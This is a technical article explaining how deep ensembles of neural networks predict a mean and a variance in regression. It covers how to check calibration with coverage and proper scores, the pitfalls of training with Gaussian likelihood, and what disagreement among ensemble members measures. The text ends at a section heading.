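# Deep ensembles for regression: predicting a mean and a variance, and checking their calibration

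## What a regression model must predict for its uncertainty to be checked

Regression means predicting a number, such as a temperature, a price or the strength of a material, from a set of inputs. A neural network trained for regression usually outputs only that number. A deep ensemble combines the outputs of a few separately trained networks to give both a prediction and an estimate of how far the true value may lie from it. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the method as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over a network's weights. The paper reported that the ensembles' uncertainty estimates were well calibrated, meaning roughly that the errors were as large as predicted. Testing this claim requires the model to output its uncertainty in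 a form that can be shown to be wrong by comparing it with observed outcomes.

### From one number to a distribution

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) ranks competing statistical methods for forecasting wind speed at a wind farm. Suppose a model predicts 8 metres per second for this afternoon and the wind then blows at 10. The error of 2 metres per second may be unusually large or ordinary, depending on how far the operator should have expected the wind to stray from 8. The prediction doesn't include that expected spread. Standard training doesn't produce an estimate of it either, because the usual loss, the mean squared error, depends only on the predicted number and the outcome.

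The model has to predict its own uncertainty because the uncertainty has to vary with the input. If every wind-speed forecast carried the model's typical past error, say 1.5 metres per second, a settled afternoon and an approaching storm would get the same error bar, which is probably too wide for the first and too narrow for the second.

A predictive distribution does this. It is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes, given the input. In the commonest case it is Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, and two numbers fix it: a mean μ, the centre, and a variance σ², the average squared distance from the centre. Both depend on the input x. The probability density at a possible outcome y is

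p(y | x) = 1/√(2πσ²) · exp(−(y − μ)² / (2σ²))

The standard deviation σ, the square root of the variance, is in the same unit as the target. (Training data contain outcomes but no variances to copy, so how a network learns σ² needs an explanation of its own, which the next section gives.)

The predicted distribution gives a prediction interval, a range that contains a stated share of the probability. For a Gaussian, the central 95% interval runs from μ − 1.96σ to μ + 1.96σ, and the central 50% interval runs from μ − 0.67σ to μ + 0.67σ. With a mean of 8 metres per second and a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% interval is 5.1 to 10.9, so a wind of 10 falls inside it.

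A prediction interval is a range for a new observation, whereas a confidence interval is a range for a quantity that nobody observes directly, such as a model parameter. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) concentrates on predictions because anyone can check whether a new observation fell inside its interval without knowing the true parameters.

The Gaussian assumption is sometimes poor. For example, a Gaussian forecast of wind speed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5 puts about 9% of its probability on negative speeds. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest heavier-tailed distributions or mixtures where the Gaussian is too restrictive, though they found it satisfactory in their experiments.

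### Calibration and sharpness

A single outcome tells us very little about whether a model's uncertainty is accurate, because a wind speed should fall outside a correct 95% interval one time in twenty. Checking the uncertainty requires many forecasts and their outcomes, to see whether about 95% of the outcomes fall inside their 95% intervals.

Gneiting and colleagues describe calibration, the agreement between predicted distributions and outcomes, as a joint property of both. Sharpness is how concentrated the predicted distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, so one can measure it before observing any outcomes. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals of a stated level. For a calibrated model, the 90% intervals cover about 90% of outcomes and the 50% intervals cover about half.

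Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, call forecasts overconfident when they are too narrow and cover too few outcomes, and underconfident when they are too wide and cover too many. Overconfidence changes the coverage of a 95% interval much more than underconfidence does. If the errors are Gaussian and the predicted standard deviation is half what it should be, the interval covers only 67% of outcomes, whereas if it is double, the interval covers 99.99%. The underconfident model therefore looks only slightly miscalibrated when judged by its coverage at 95%, although its intervals are twice as wide as they need to be.

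Usage varies here. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, reserve "calibrated" for models that are also accurate. The narrower sense, agreement between predicted uncertainty and actual errors, is more useful for comparing ensembles with single networks, because accuracy and calibration can come apart:

- Model A has errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 and predicts σ = 0.1. Its 95% intervals cover about 30% of outcomes.
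- Model B has errors with a standard deviation of 3 and predicts σ = 3. Its 95% intervals cover 95%.

Model A is six times as accurate and badly overconfident. Model B is calibrated, and for many purposes useless.

Gneiting and colleagues use a small simulation to show that a forecast can have correct coverage and still be wider than necessary. Write N(a, b) for a Gaussian with mean a and variance b. On each occasion, a number w, representing the current weather, is drawn from N(0, 1), and the outcome is then drawn from N(w, 1). An ideal forecaster sees w and predicts N(w, 1). A "climatological" forecaster ignores w and always predicts N(0, 2), the overall distribution of outcomes. Both have exactly the right coverage at every level. But the climatological forecaster issues the same forecast whatever the weather, and its 95% interval is 5.5 units wide, compared with 3.9 for the ideal forecaster.

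The climatological forecast is calibrated only on average over all cases. Its 95% interval covers 78% of outcomes when w is 2 and over 99% when w is 0. Later sections describe tests over all cases and tests among cases with similar predicted variance, which can give different results.

Calibration alone is thus too weak a goal. Gneiting and colleagues proposed making predictions as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated, and forecasters have widely accepted this aim.

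### Noise and ignorance

The two usual explanations for a model's uncertainty are randomness in the outcome and a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a flipped coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds both times. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but they have no comparable way to find out how the coin will land.

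In regression, aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in the target that remains when the input is known. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the right prediction, which more data or a better model could reduce. In a wind farm forecast, gusts that can't be predicted from any instrument's readings contribute aleatoric uncertainty. If the model was trained only on mild weather, its forecast for a hurricane also has epistemic uncertainty.

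The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the choice of inputs. In the simulation above, a forecaster who cannot see w faces a variance of 2 that no number of past outcomes will reduce, so all of it is aleatoric. If w is added to the inputs, a model can learn to explain half of that variance, but with little data it may learn the relationship badly. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same observation about classification, where adding a feature lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty because the richer problem needs more data.

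The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the model class. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship leaves some error however much data there is. *Position* (2025), a paper about uncertainty in language-model agents, describes two views of this error. One counts it as aleatoric because no model in the chosen class removes it, and the other counts it as epistemic because a more flexible model would. The definition given above matches the second view. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention rather than something intrinsic to the data. That is right for most applied work, but Haußmann and colleagues point to radioactive decay as an exception. In standard quantum mechanics its randomness is physical law, and no richer model makes it predictable.

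*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some non-aleatoric uncertainty does not shrink with any amount of data of the kind the model meets in use, but disappears after one observation of a different kind. A rough example is a wind gauge with an unknown constant offset. A million more readings from the gauge won't reveal the offset, but one comparison with a trusted instrument will.

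Splitting uncertainty into noise and ignorance has a limited role in checking a forecast. The difference between an outcome and the predicted mean doesn't show how much came from each, so coverage tests only the total uncertainty. The split matters for deciding what to do next, such as whether collecting more data is worth the money.

### Scores that reward an honest distribution

Comparing an ensemble with a single network is easier with one number than with separate measures of calibration and sharpness. A scoring rule assigns a number to each pair of predicted distribution and outcome, and the average over many cases ranks the models. The scores here are penalties, so lower is better.

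Squared error plus predicted variance, (y − μ)² + σ², penalizes both inaccuracy and vagueness, but it is unsuitable for checking uncertainty. In the simulation, the ideal forecaster's average penalty is 2, with 1 from the unavoidable squared error and 1 from the variance. A forecaster with the same means who falsely reports a variance of zero has an average penalty of only 1. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives this rule as an example of an improper score, under which a forecaster does best by hiding the uncertainty.

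A scoring rule S is proper if no forecast beats the truth on average. Formally, when outcomes y follow a distribution G, the expected penalty for predicting G is at most the expected penalty for predicting any other distribution F:

E[S(G, y)] ≤ E[S(F, y)]

A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true distribution minimizes the expected score. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use "proper" for this stricter condition. Work on regression mostly uses two strictly proper scores.

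The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the predicted density at the outcome. For a Gaussian it is

NLL = ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second term penalizes errors that are large relative to the predicted standard deviation, and the first penalizes wide predictions. For a given error, the sum is lowest when σ equals the size of that error, which is why the same formula can serve as a training loss. The score means little on its own because it depends on the units used; converting the wind speeds from metres per second to kilometres per hour adds 1.28 to every score.

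The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole cumulative distribution F, the predicted probability of an outcome at or below each value z, with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

where 1{z ≥ y} equals 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. For a Gaussian, with u = (y − μ)/σ, and with φ and Φ the density and cumulative distribution of N(0, 1), the integral has a closed form:

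CRPS = σ [ u(2Φ(u) − 1) + 2φ(u) − 1/√π ]

The CRPS penalizes probability placed far from the outcome, in proportion to the distance. It has the same unit as the target, and it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

The NLL penalizes outcomes far from the mean more heavily than the CRPS does. With σ = 1, an outcome four standard deviations from the mean scores 8.9 under the NLL and 3.4 under the CRPS; at eight standard deviations, the scores are 32.9 and 7.4. A few such outcomes can therefore dominate an average NLL.

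The two scores also lean in opposite directions when the variance is wrong. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, proved that with the mean correct, the Gaussian NLL charges more for a standard deviation that is too small by some factor than for one too large by the same factor, and that the CRPS does the reverse. Bosse and colleagues had described the CRPS as treating the two errors similarly, so this is a correction. Working out the expected scores in the simulation, with two miscalibrated forecasters added, shows the size of the effect:

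| Forecast | Coverage of 95% interval | Expected NLL | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, N(w, 1) | 95% | 1.42 | 0.56 |
| Climatological, N(0, 2) | 95% | 1.77 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation halved, N(w, ¼) | 67% | 2.23 | 0.61 |
| Standard deviation doubled, N(w, 4) | 99.99% | 1.74 | 0.66 |

Both scores rank the ideal forecast first, as proper scores must, ahead of the climatological forecast, which is equally calibrated but less sharp. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) shows more generally that minimizing a proper score amounts to maximizing sharpness among forecasts with a strong form of calibration, in which the outcomes that occur when a given distribution is predicted do have that distribution.

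The NLL and the CRPS rank the same forecaster first but order the others differently. The NLL ranks the overconfident forecaster last, behind the one who ignores the weather, while the CRPS ranks the overconfident forecaster second. So a method that mainly widens the predictions can look like a clear gain under the NLL but a modest gain, or even a loss, under the CRPS. Combining networks widens the predictions, so the choice of score matters when judging ensembles.

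### What a deep ensemble is

A probabilistic network outputs a mean and a variance for each input instead of a single number. A deep ensemble consists of several such networks, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five by default. Each member trains on the full data set but starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different random order, so the members' predictions differ somewhat. The ensemble's mean is the average of the members' means. Its variance is the average of the members' predicted variances, which represents aleatoric uncertainty, plus the variance of their means, which measures their disagreement and represents epistemic uncertainty. Since the second term is never negative, the ensemble's variance is never smaller than the average of its members' variances. Whether the extra variance improves calibration depends on how wide the members' predictions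 already were and how much averaging the means reduces the error.

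## Training one network to predict a mean and a variance

The data contain no variances, so each network in the ensemble has to learn them from its own errors. *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (Nix and Weigend, 1994) showed how to do this, and deep ensembles still use the method with small changes.

### Two outputs and one loss

Nix and Weigend added a second output unit to an ordinary regression network, so that it outputs a variance σ² as well as a mean μ. A variance has to be positive, so they passed the second output through an exponential function. They also gave the variance unit its own hidden layer, which takes in both the original inputs and the features the network has formed for predicting the mean. In their experience, connecting the variance unit directly to the mean's features gave worse results.

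Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use a simpler design, in which both numbers come from the final layer. The raw second output s becomes a variance through the softplus function plus a small constant:

σ² = log(1 + exp(s)) + 10⁻⁶

Softplus is near zero when s is very negative and near s when s is large, so it rises more gently than an exponential. The constant keeps the loss from dividing by zero.

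In this design the two outputs share every hidden layer, which can improve the predictions. *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty* (2025) compares ways to predict how much a radio signal weakens on its way to a receiver, with 60 training runs for each. The average validation NLL was 3.37 for networks that shared all hidden layers and 3.46 for pairs of separate networks, whose results varied about ten times as much from run to run.

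Both outputs train on the Gaussian NLL, L = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Gradient descent needs the derivative of this loss with respect to each output. Training then moves the output a small step in the opposite direction. The derivatives are

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ²

∂L/∂σ² = 1/(2σ²) − (y − μ)²/(2σ⁴) = [σ² − (y − μ)²] / (2σ⁴)

The derivative of the loss with respect to the predicted variance is zero when the variance equals the squared error. Training raises the variance when the squared error is larger and lowers it when the squared error is smaller. The squared error therefore serves as the target for the variance, which has no label in the data. Nix and Weigend called this target "invented".

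A network that gives similar outputs for similar inputs can't fit its variance to each squared error separately, so the variance settles near the average squared error for similar inputs. Suppose it predicts a mean wind speed of 8 metres per second on three nearly identical afternoons, and the wind blows at 7, 8 and 10. The squared errors are 1, 0 and 4, so the variance settles near 5/3, a standard deviation of about 1.3 metres per second.

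This average includes more than noise. Write m(x) for the true mean at input x and τ²(x) for the variance of the outcomes around it. The expected squared error is then

E[(y − μ(x))²] = τ²(x) + (μ(x) − m(x))²

The predicted variance moves towards the noise variance plus the squared error of the network's own mean. A deep ensemble treats the average of its members' variances as aleatoric uncertainty, but that average also includes errors that a better model would remove. Nix and Weigend used this effect on recordings of a laser's intensity, where the only noise was rounding, so the predicted variances mainly showed where the network fitted badly.

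Dividing by σ² in the first derivative can improve the predicted mean. An error in a noisy region is weak evidence about the true mean, so it makes sense to give it less weight, as classical weighted regression does. Nix and Weigend tested this on 1,000 points from a known curve with noise that varied along it, and evaluated the result on 100,000 new points. With squared error alone, the mean squared error was 0.593 of the targets' variance. Training on the full loss reduced it to 0.570, compared with 0.563 for the true curve. The predicted variances were also good, with 67.0% of new outcomes falling within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, compared with 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact Gaussian. *Halo* (2026) reports a similar benefit in time-series forecasting, where networks that also learned a scale made better point forecasts.

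### Regions that stay badly fitted

The weight 1/σ² is appropriate when σ² measures noise. But σ² also grows wherever the mean is wrong, and then the weight reduces the signal that would correct the mean. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, worked out the consequence. If the variance has already adapted to the squared error, the mean's derivative becomes

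(μ − y) / (μ − y)² = 1 / (μ − y)

The gradient with respect to the predicted mean then has size 10 at a point with an error of 0.1 and size 1 at a point with an error of 1, so the points that already fit well get the most correction. Under squared error the gradients would be 0.1 and 1.

Their main example is a sine wave, y = 0.4 sin(2πx), with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained with squared error fitted it within 100,000 updates. The same kind of network trained with the NLL still fitted much of the wave badly after ten million. It first learned roughly the best straight line through the wave, with a variance that matched the errors, and this state is stable because the errors above and below the line cancel. The network then began to fit the curve at one end, where the variance shrank and the gradients grew. A flat line through the wave has an error variance of about 0.08,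 against 0.0001 where the fit is good, so an error of a given size produces a gradient about 800 times as large in the fitted part as in the rest.

Seitzer and colleagues also describe this as a change in the data, because the mean's gradient is the one that squared error would give if training drew each point with probability proportional to 1/σ². In the sine example, the probability of drawing a point from the badly fitted part fell from about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same suppression of the mean for data in which some target values are rare.

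Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, reproduced the sine result and added a second explanation, that the loss has several local minima. In their example, half the outcomes come from N(2, 0.5²) and half from N(5, 0.1²), and the model has a separate variance for each half but a single mean for both. The NLL has one minimum with the mean near 2 and another with it near 5. The minimum near 5 is lower by about 0.8 per point, but gradient descent that starts near 2 stays there.

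The points that training neglects may be the important ones. In data on a sliding object, Seitzer and colleagues found that the points with high predicted uncertainty recorded the physical interactions that were most important for the model to learn, and that training had handled these difficult cases as if they were noisy.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 13 prediction targets from molecules, face photographs and tables. Networks trained with the plain NLL had a mean absolute error at most 7% larger than networks trained only to predict the mean, and on several targets their error was smaller. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers stopped training when the validation NLL was lowest, before the mean had finished improving. Early stopping can't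 explain the sine example, which ran for ten million updates. The neglect is probably most severe where the outcomes have little noise and part of the curve is hard to fit, as in the sine wave.

### Variances too small for new data

A flexible network can fail in the opposite direction, as Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*. If a standard deviation output is added to a network whose mean already has a very low error on the training data, training can reduce the NLL by lowering the standard deviation to match the small training errors, without changing the mean. Errors on new data are larger, but the predicted standard deviations stay low, so the model is overconfident.

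As the training error approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to the variance approaches 1/(2σ²). This is always positive, so training keeps lowering the variance, and the derivative grows as the variance shrinks. With the minimum variance of 10⁻⁶, the standard deviation can fall to 0.001. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.001 reduces the loss on a perfectly fitted training point by 4.6, but for a new outcome 0.1 away from the predicted mean, it raises the squared-error term from 0.5 to 5,000.

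Nix and Weigend saw a mild form of this in the laser data, where 94.9% of the training outcomes but only 88.0% of the new ones fell within two predicted standard deviations of the predicted mean. This happened even though they had set a minimum variance of 0.25, chosen because the recordings were accurate only to within 0.5. A minimum based on the accuracy of the measurements limits the collapse more than a minimum of 10⁻⁶ does.

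The effect is much stronger in large modern networks. In tests by Jordahn and colleagues, a network trained with plain NLL to predict one molecular energy had a test NLL of 28.5. Multiplying all its variances by a single constant fitted on held-out data lowered this to −2.93. For predicting age from face photographs, the same method lowered the NLL from 27.4 to 3.37. The change was small on the two tabular data sets, where Jordahn and colleagues suggest that training stopped before the network had fitted every point.

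### How regularization decides between the two failures

A regularization penalty on the size of a network's weights makes its output a smoother function of the input. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, used separate networks for the mean and for the inverse of the variance. They varied the strength of the total penalty relative to the NLL and how that penalty was divided between the two networks.

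When nearly all of the penalty falls on the mean network, the mean is flat and the variance network fits the remaining errors, so the mean's fit is neglected over the whole input range. When nearly all of it falls on the variance network, the mean passes through the training points and the predicted variances collapse. The same happens when the total penalty is weak, however it is divided between the two networks. A very strong total penalty makes both outputs constant. Both functions fit the data without overfitting in a region between these extremes.

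The boundaries can be sharp, so a small change in the penalty can switch a model from one failure to the other. Wong-Toi and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the networks with arbitrary smooth functions and penalized their slopes, so the pattern doesn't depend on a particular architecture. In their theory, the loss has no minimum without regularization.

They suggest searching along one diagonal of the grid of the two settings, which should always cross the good region. Trying N values of each setting then takes N training runs instead of N².

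Sluijterman and colleagues give a simpler argument for penalizing the mean and the variance separately. The best penalty depends on how smooth the function is, and the mean and the variance need not be equally smooth. If the noise is constant, for example, the variance function is flat whatever the mean looks like. They trained four networks on a parabola with varying noise, keeping the mean's penalty fixed and reducing the variance's penalty from one network to the next. The largest variance penalty made the predicted variance constant, and a moderate one gave good fits for both the mean and the variance. With a smaller penalty, the network raised the variance on one side of the parabola instead of learning the curve there, and with no penalty it didn't learn the mean at all.

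Separate penalties are hard to apply in the usual design with one shared body, though, because they need at least partly separate networks. Jordahn and colleagues also object that regularizing the mean to protect the variance may reduce accuracy, since a network with many more weights than data points can fit its training data perfectly and still predict new outcomes well.

### Changing how the two outputs train

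The oldest remedy is a warm-up, in which training holds the variance constant until the mean has reached a sensible fit. Nix and Weigend split this into three phases:

1. Train the mean with squared error on one half of the data, and stop when the error on the other half is lowest.
2. Freeze the mean and train the variance on the second half, whose errors the first phase hasn't reduced.
3. Divide the data again and train everything on the full NLL.

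Sluijterman and colleagues found that a warm-up alone was enough to fit the sine wave. After the warm-up, keeping the mean fixed worked about as well as training both outputs together. The warm-up adds little overhead, but someone has to decide when it ends.

Seitzer and colleagues instead changed the loss. Their β-NLL multiplies each case's NLL by σ²ᵝ and treats that factor as a constant when computing derivatives. The mean's derivative becomes

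(μ − y) / σ²⁻²ᵝ

With β = 0 this is the ordinary NLL, and with β = 1 the mean gets the same gradient as under squared error. They recommend β = 0.5, which divides the error by the standard deviation instead of the variance. In the sine example this reduces the imbalance from about 800 to about 28.

β-NLL was tested on 12 data sets from UCI, a public collection of mostly small tables. With β = 0.5, its error in the mean was statistically indistinguishable from the best method's on seven of them, compared with five for the ordinary NLL and all 12 for squared error. On a simulated robot arm that picks up objects, the error over five random seeds fell from 0.00163 with the ordinary NLL to 0.00096 with β-NLL, and the average log-likelihood rose from 18.7 to 24.7. Student's t, a heavier-tailed distribution, reached a log-likelihood of 30.4 on the same task but had a larger error than β-NLL.

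The gain in accuracy sometimes comes with a lower likelihood. In estimating depth from photographs, β = 0.5 made the mean slightly more accurate but lowered the log-likelihood from −4.52 to −7.50. The weighted loss is also unsuitable for judging the model, so one has to monitor the ordinary NLL separately.

Wong-Toi and colleagues report much worse results for β-NLL. On the UCI concrete data, its mean squared error averaged 15.0 over six runs, compared with 0.11 for their own regularized model. A constant prediction would score about 1 on these standardized targets, so some runs must have failed badly. Other researchers got an error of about 0.07 with β-NLL on the same data, which suggests that the training set-up, not the loss, was at fault. The regularized model also failed on one data set, housing prices, where its error of 1.22 was no better than that of a constant prediction.

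Those other researchers were Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, who separated the two signals completely. They multiply the mean's derivative by σ², which cancels the division, and they stop the variance's signal from reaching the shared layers. If z stands for the shared features and square brackets mark quantities that count as constants, the loss is

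½(y − μ)² − log N(y; [μ], σ²([z]))

The mean and the shared layers now receive the same updates as in a network trained for the mean alone. With the same random seed, these parts of the two networks stay identical at every step, so the mean is equally accurate.

Stirn and colleagues compared methods on 11 UCI data sets with ten-fold cross-validation, which tests each model on cases it didn't train on. Their method had the lowest error, or tied for it, on all 11, and the ordinary NLL did so on one. The largest gaps were on data a mean-only network predicts almost perfectly. On ship propulsion data, for instance, the error was 0.025 of the target's standard deviation for their method and 0.533 for the ordinary NLL.

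They also report the best calibration on eight of the 11, but this count leaves out any method whose mean was significantly worse than the mean-only network's. On the Boston housing data, training with the ordinary NLL was excluded for this reason, though it gave a lower calibration error than their method and an average test NLL of 2.04, compared with 17.4. Their method's mean was accurate, but its variances were too small.

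Stirn and colleagues' method also loses the benefit of giving noisy regions less weight. On six gene-silencing data sets, β-NLL with β = 0.5 had the lowest error or tied for it every time, while their method did so on three. However, their method was better calibrated on most of the data sets.

The network can also output μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²) instead of μ and σ². *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) uses this form because joint training is unstable. In tests by Jordahn and colleagues, it didn't prevent the collapse either, and the test NLL for the molecular energy was still 20.2 before any correction.

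None of these changes removes the cause of overconfidence, because the variance is still fitted to errors on the points used to train the mean. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested this on networks that infer the parameters of a simulation. Both β-NLL with β = 1 and a version of Stirn and colleagues' loss remained overconfident. Cross-fitting fits the variance to the errors of a mean trained on other data, and β-NLL closed less than a tenth of the gap in log-likelihood to cross-fitting.

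### Fitting the variance afterwards

Jordahn and colleagues apply the second phase of Nix and Weigend's procedure to modern networks and skip the third. They train a network to predict only the mean, freeze it, and fit the variance on held-out data by minimizing the NLL. The variance is a softplus of a weighted sum of the network's internal features, so this step takes about an hour on an ordinary processor.

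The choice of features matters because a network trained only to predict the mean may discard information about the noise. For example, if one input determines the mean and another determines how much the outcomes vary, the second doesn't help predict the mean, so the network may discard it before the last layer. They therefore fit one variance model on each of several layers and average the resulting Gaussians. The Gaussians all have the same mean, so this isn't a deep ensemble, whose members can predict different means.

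For a fair comparison, they rescaled the variances of the competing methods on the same held-out data. Their method had the lowest test NLL on 10 of the 13 targets. On the molecular energy mentioned above, it reached −3.46, compared with −2.93 for the ordinary NLL and −2.86 for β-NLL. The gap was smaller for age prediction, where their method reached 3.25, the ordinary NLL 3.37 and β-NLL 3.32. β-NLL was clearly better on California housing prices, with 0.434 compared with 0.519 for their method, and on one molecular property where the mean-only network was less accurate. On another molecular energy, their method needed only 200 held-out points to beat the jointly trained networks.

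A low NLL didn't guarantee correct coverage. Averaged over the 13 targets, the method's 80% intervals were too wide, covering 88.6% of test outcomes, while its 99% intervals covered 98.8%.

This method requires held-out data and gives up any benefit that a learned variance brings to the mean. It also changes what the variance measures, because errors on held-out data include those caused by training on a limited sample. The fitted variance therefore already covers part of the epistemic uncertainty, and adding the members' disagreement to it in a deep ensemble can count that part twice.

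### Choices for someone training a member today

A sensible first step is to train the same network with squared error alone, which shows how accurate the mean can be. For a member trained from scratch, a good default is then to hold out some data and train the mean and variance jointly after a warm-up. If the variance is later corrected on held-out data, the held-out error of the mean is a better signal for when to stop than the held-out NLL.

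If the mean is clearly worse than the squared-error network's, β-NLL with β = 0.5 is an easy next step, and Stirn and colleagues' loss guarantees that the mean will match the squared-error network's. If a large network is already trained, fitting the variance afterwards avoids retraining it. A Student's t output is worth trying when occasional large errors dominate the NLL.

The two failures look different on held-out data:

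| Check | Neglected regions | Collapsed variance |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the mean, compared with a squared-error network | Clearly larger | Similar |
| Average of (y − μ)²/σ² | Near 1 | Far above 1 |
| NLL during training | Levels off at a poor value | Falls, then rises while the mean still improves |
| Predicted variances | Large where the errors follow a visible pattern | Tiny almost everywhere, many near the minimum |

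The average of (y − μ)²/σ² on the training data is near 1 in both cases, because training adjusts the overall level of the variance until it is. The collapse is therefore visible only on held-out data.

Neglect is harder to detect from the uncertainty alone, because the large variances match the large errors. If a network predicts a flat line through the sine wave, with a variance that matches its errors, its 95% intervals cover every outcome and its 50% intervals cover about 32%. In a check at the 95% level alone, the network would look slightly underconfident, even though it has missed the curve.

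## Training several networks, and what their disagreement measures

A single probabilistic network predicts one mean at each input, and its predicted variance doesn't show how much that mean depends on chance in training, such as the random initial weights. Training the same network several times and taking the variance of the predicted means measures this dependence. This variance, the disagreement D, is the part of an ensemble's uncertainty that can't be computed from a single member.

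### The recipe

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train each of the M members on the full training set with the NLL, using different random initial weights and a different random order of examples for each. The members don't interact, so they can train at the same time on separate machines. Optionally, adversarial examples can be added during training.

An adversarial example is a training input shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss:

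x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

Here ε is 1% of each input's range. The network then minimizes the loss at x and x′ together, with the same target for both, which makes its predictions smoother around the training points. This didn't significantly help on regression data. On the ship propulsion data it raised a single network's NLL from −5.65 to −4.08, so there is little reason to include it by default.

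In some ensembles, each network outputs only a mean. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes ten such networks that predict the results of simulated crashes, with a band that extends two standard deviations of the networks' means on each side of their average. The band leaves out noise variance, so it isn't a prediction interval. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the disagreement among five such networks as the whole predictive variance on one large data set, the 80% intervals covered only 20% of outcomes.

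### Full data or bootstrap samples

The older way to make members differ is bagging, which trains each one on a bootstrap sample: N examples drawn with replacement from the N available. The chance that a given example appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632

Under bagging, each member trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples. Bagging suits models whose training always ends at the same solution, because the members would otherwise be identical. Neural networks already differ through their starting weights, and they usually predict better with more data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues got worse results with bagging, and *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) reported no improvement from it. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, found that bootstrapping often raised the root mean squared error by around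 20%.

Cross-validation also produces several trained networks, which could be used as an ensemble. In five-fold cross-validation, each network is trained without a different fifth of the data. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) warns that such a network may look uncertain about a case merely because its own training set lacked similar examples.

### Why members agree near the training data

Training forces every member to fit the same outcomes, but it constrains them much less where there are no outcomes to fit. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, give a formula for this in an idealized case: a very wide network, trained to convergence on squared error with a penalty λ for moving its weights away from their starting values. If s is the function the network computes before training, the trained network is

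f(x) = s(x) + k(x)ᵀ (K + λnI)⁻¹ (y − s(X))

where X and y are the n training inputs and targets. The matrix K holds a similarity score for each pair of training inputs, and k(x) holds the scores between x and each training input. Roughly, the score for two inputs reflects how much a training step on one changes the output at the other.

Take a single training point with target 2, λ = 0, and a similarity of 1 between the point and itself. The two members below start from different functions:

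| Input | Similarity to training point | Outputs before training | Outputs after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training point | 1 | 0.5 and −0.3 | 2 and 2 |
| Nearby input | 0.9 | 0.45 and −0.25 | 1.80 and 1.82 |
| Distant input | 0.2 | 0.4 and −0.6 | 0.70 and −0.14 |

Training removes the part of each member's starting function that can be determined from that function's values at the training inputs. The members disagree because the parts that remain differ. The targets y are the same for every member, so they cancel when one member's prediction is subtracted from another's. In this idealized case, the disagreement therefore depends on where the training inputs lie, but not on how noisy the outcomes were or how hard the true curve is to learn.

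The networks' disagreement also depends on how the user sets up training. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* gives a formula for networks that fit their training data exactly, in which the disagreement is proportional to the square of the scale of the initial weights, so doubling that scale quadruples the disagreement even when the training data are the same.

Practical networks are narrower and often stop training early, so they follow this pattern less closely. In regression with almost no noise, Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues (*NOMU*, 2022) found some ensembles that disagreed too much at the training points and others that disagreed too little far from them. Disagreement also depends on architecture. Graph neural networks, which combine information from neighbouring nodes in a graph, tend to converge to very similar functions. In the regression tests of *Do Deep Ensembles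 Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), the disagreement between members was far smaller than the variance they predicted, even on shifted data where errors grew. Members can therefore agree closely because they make the same mistake.

### Variation from the seed and variation from the data

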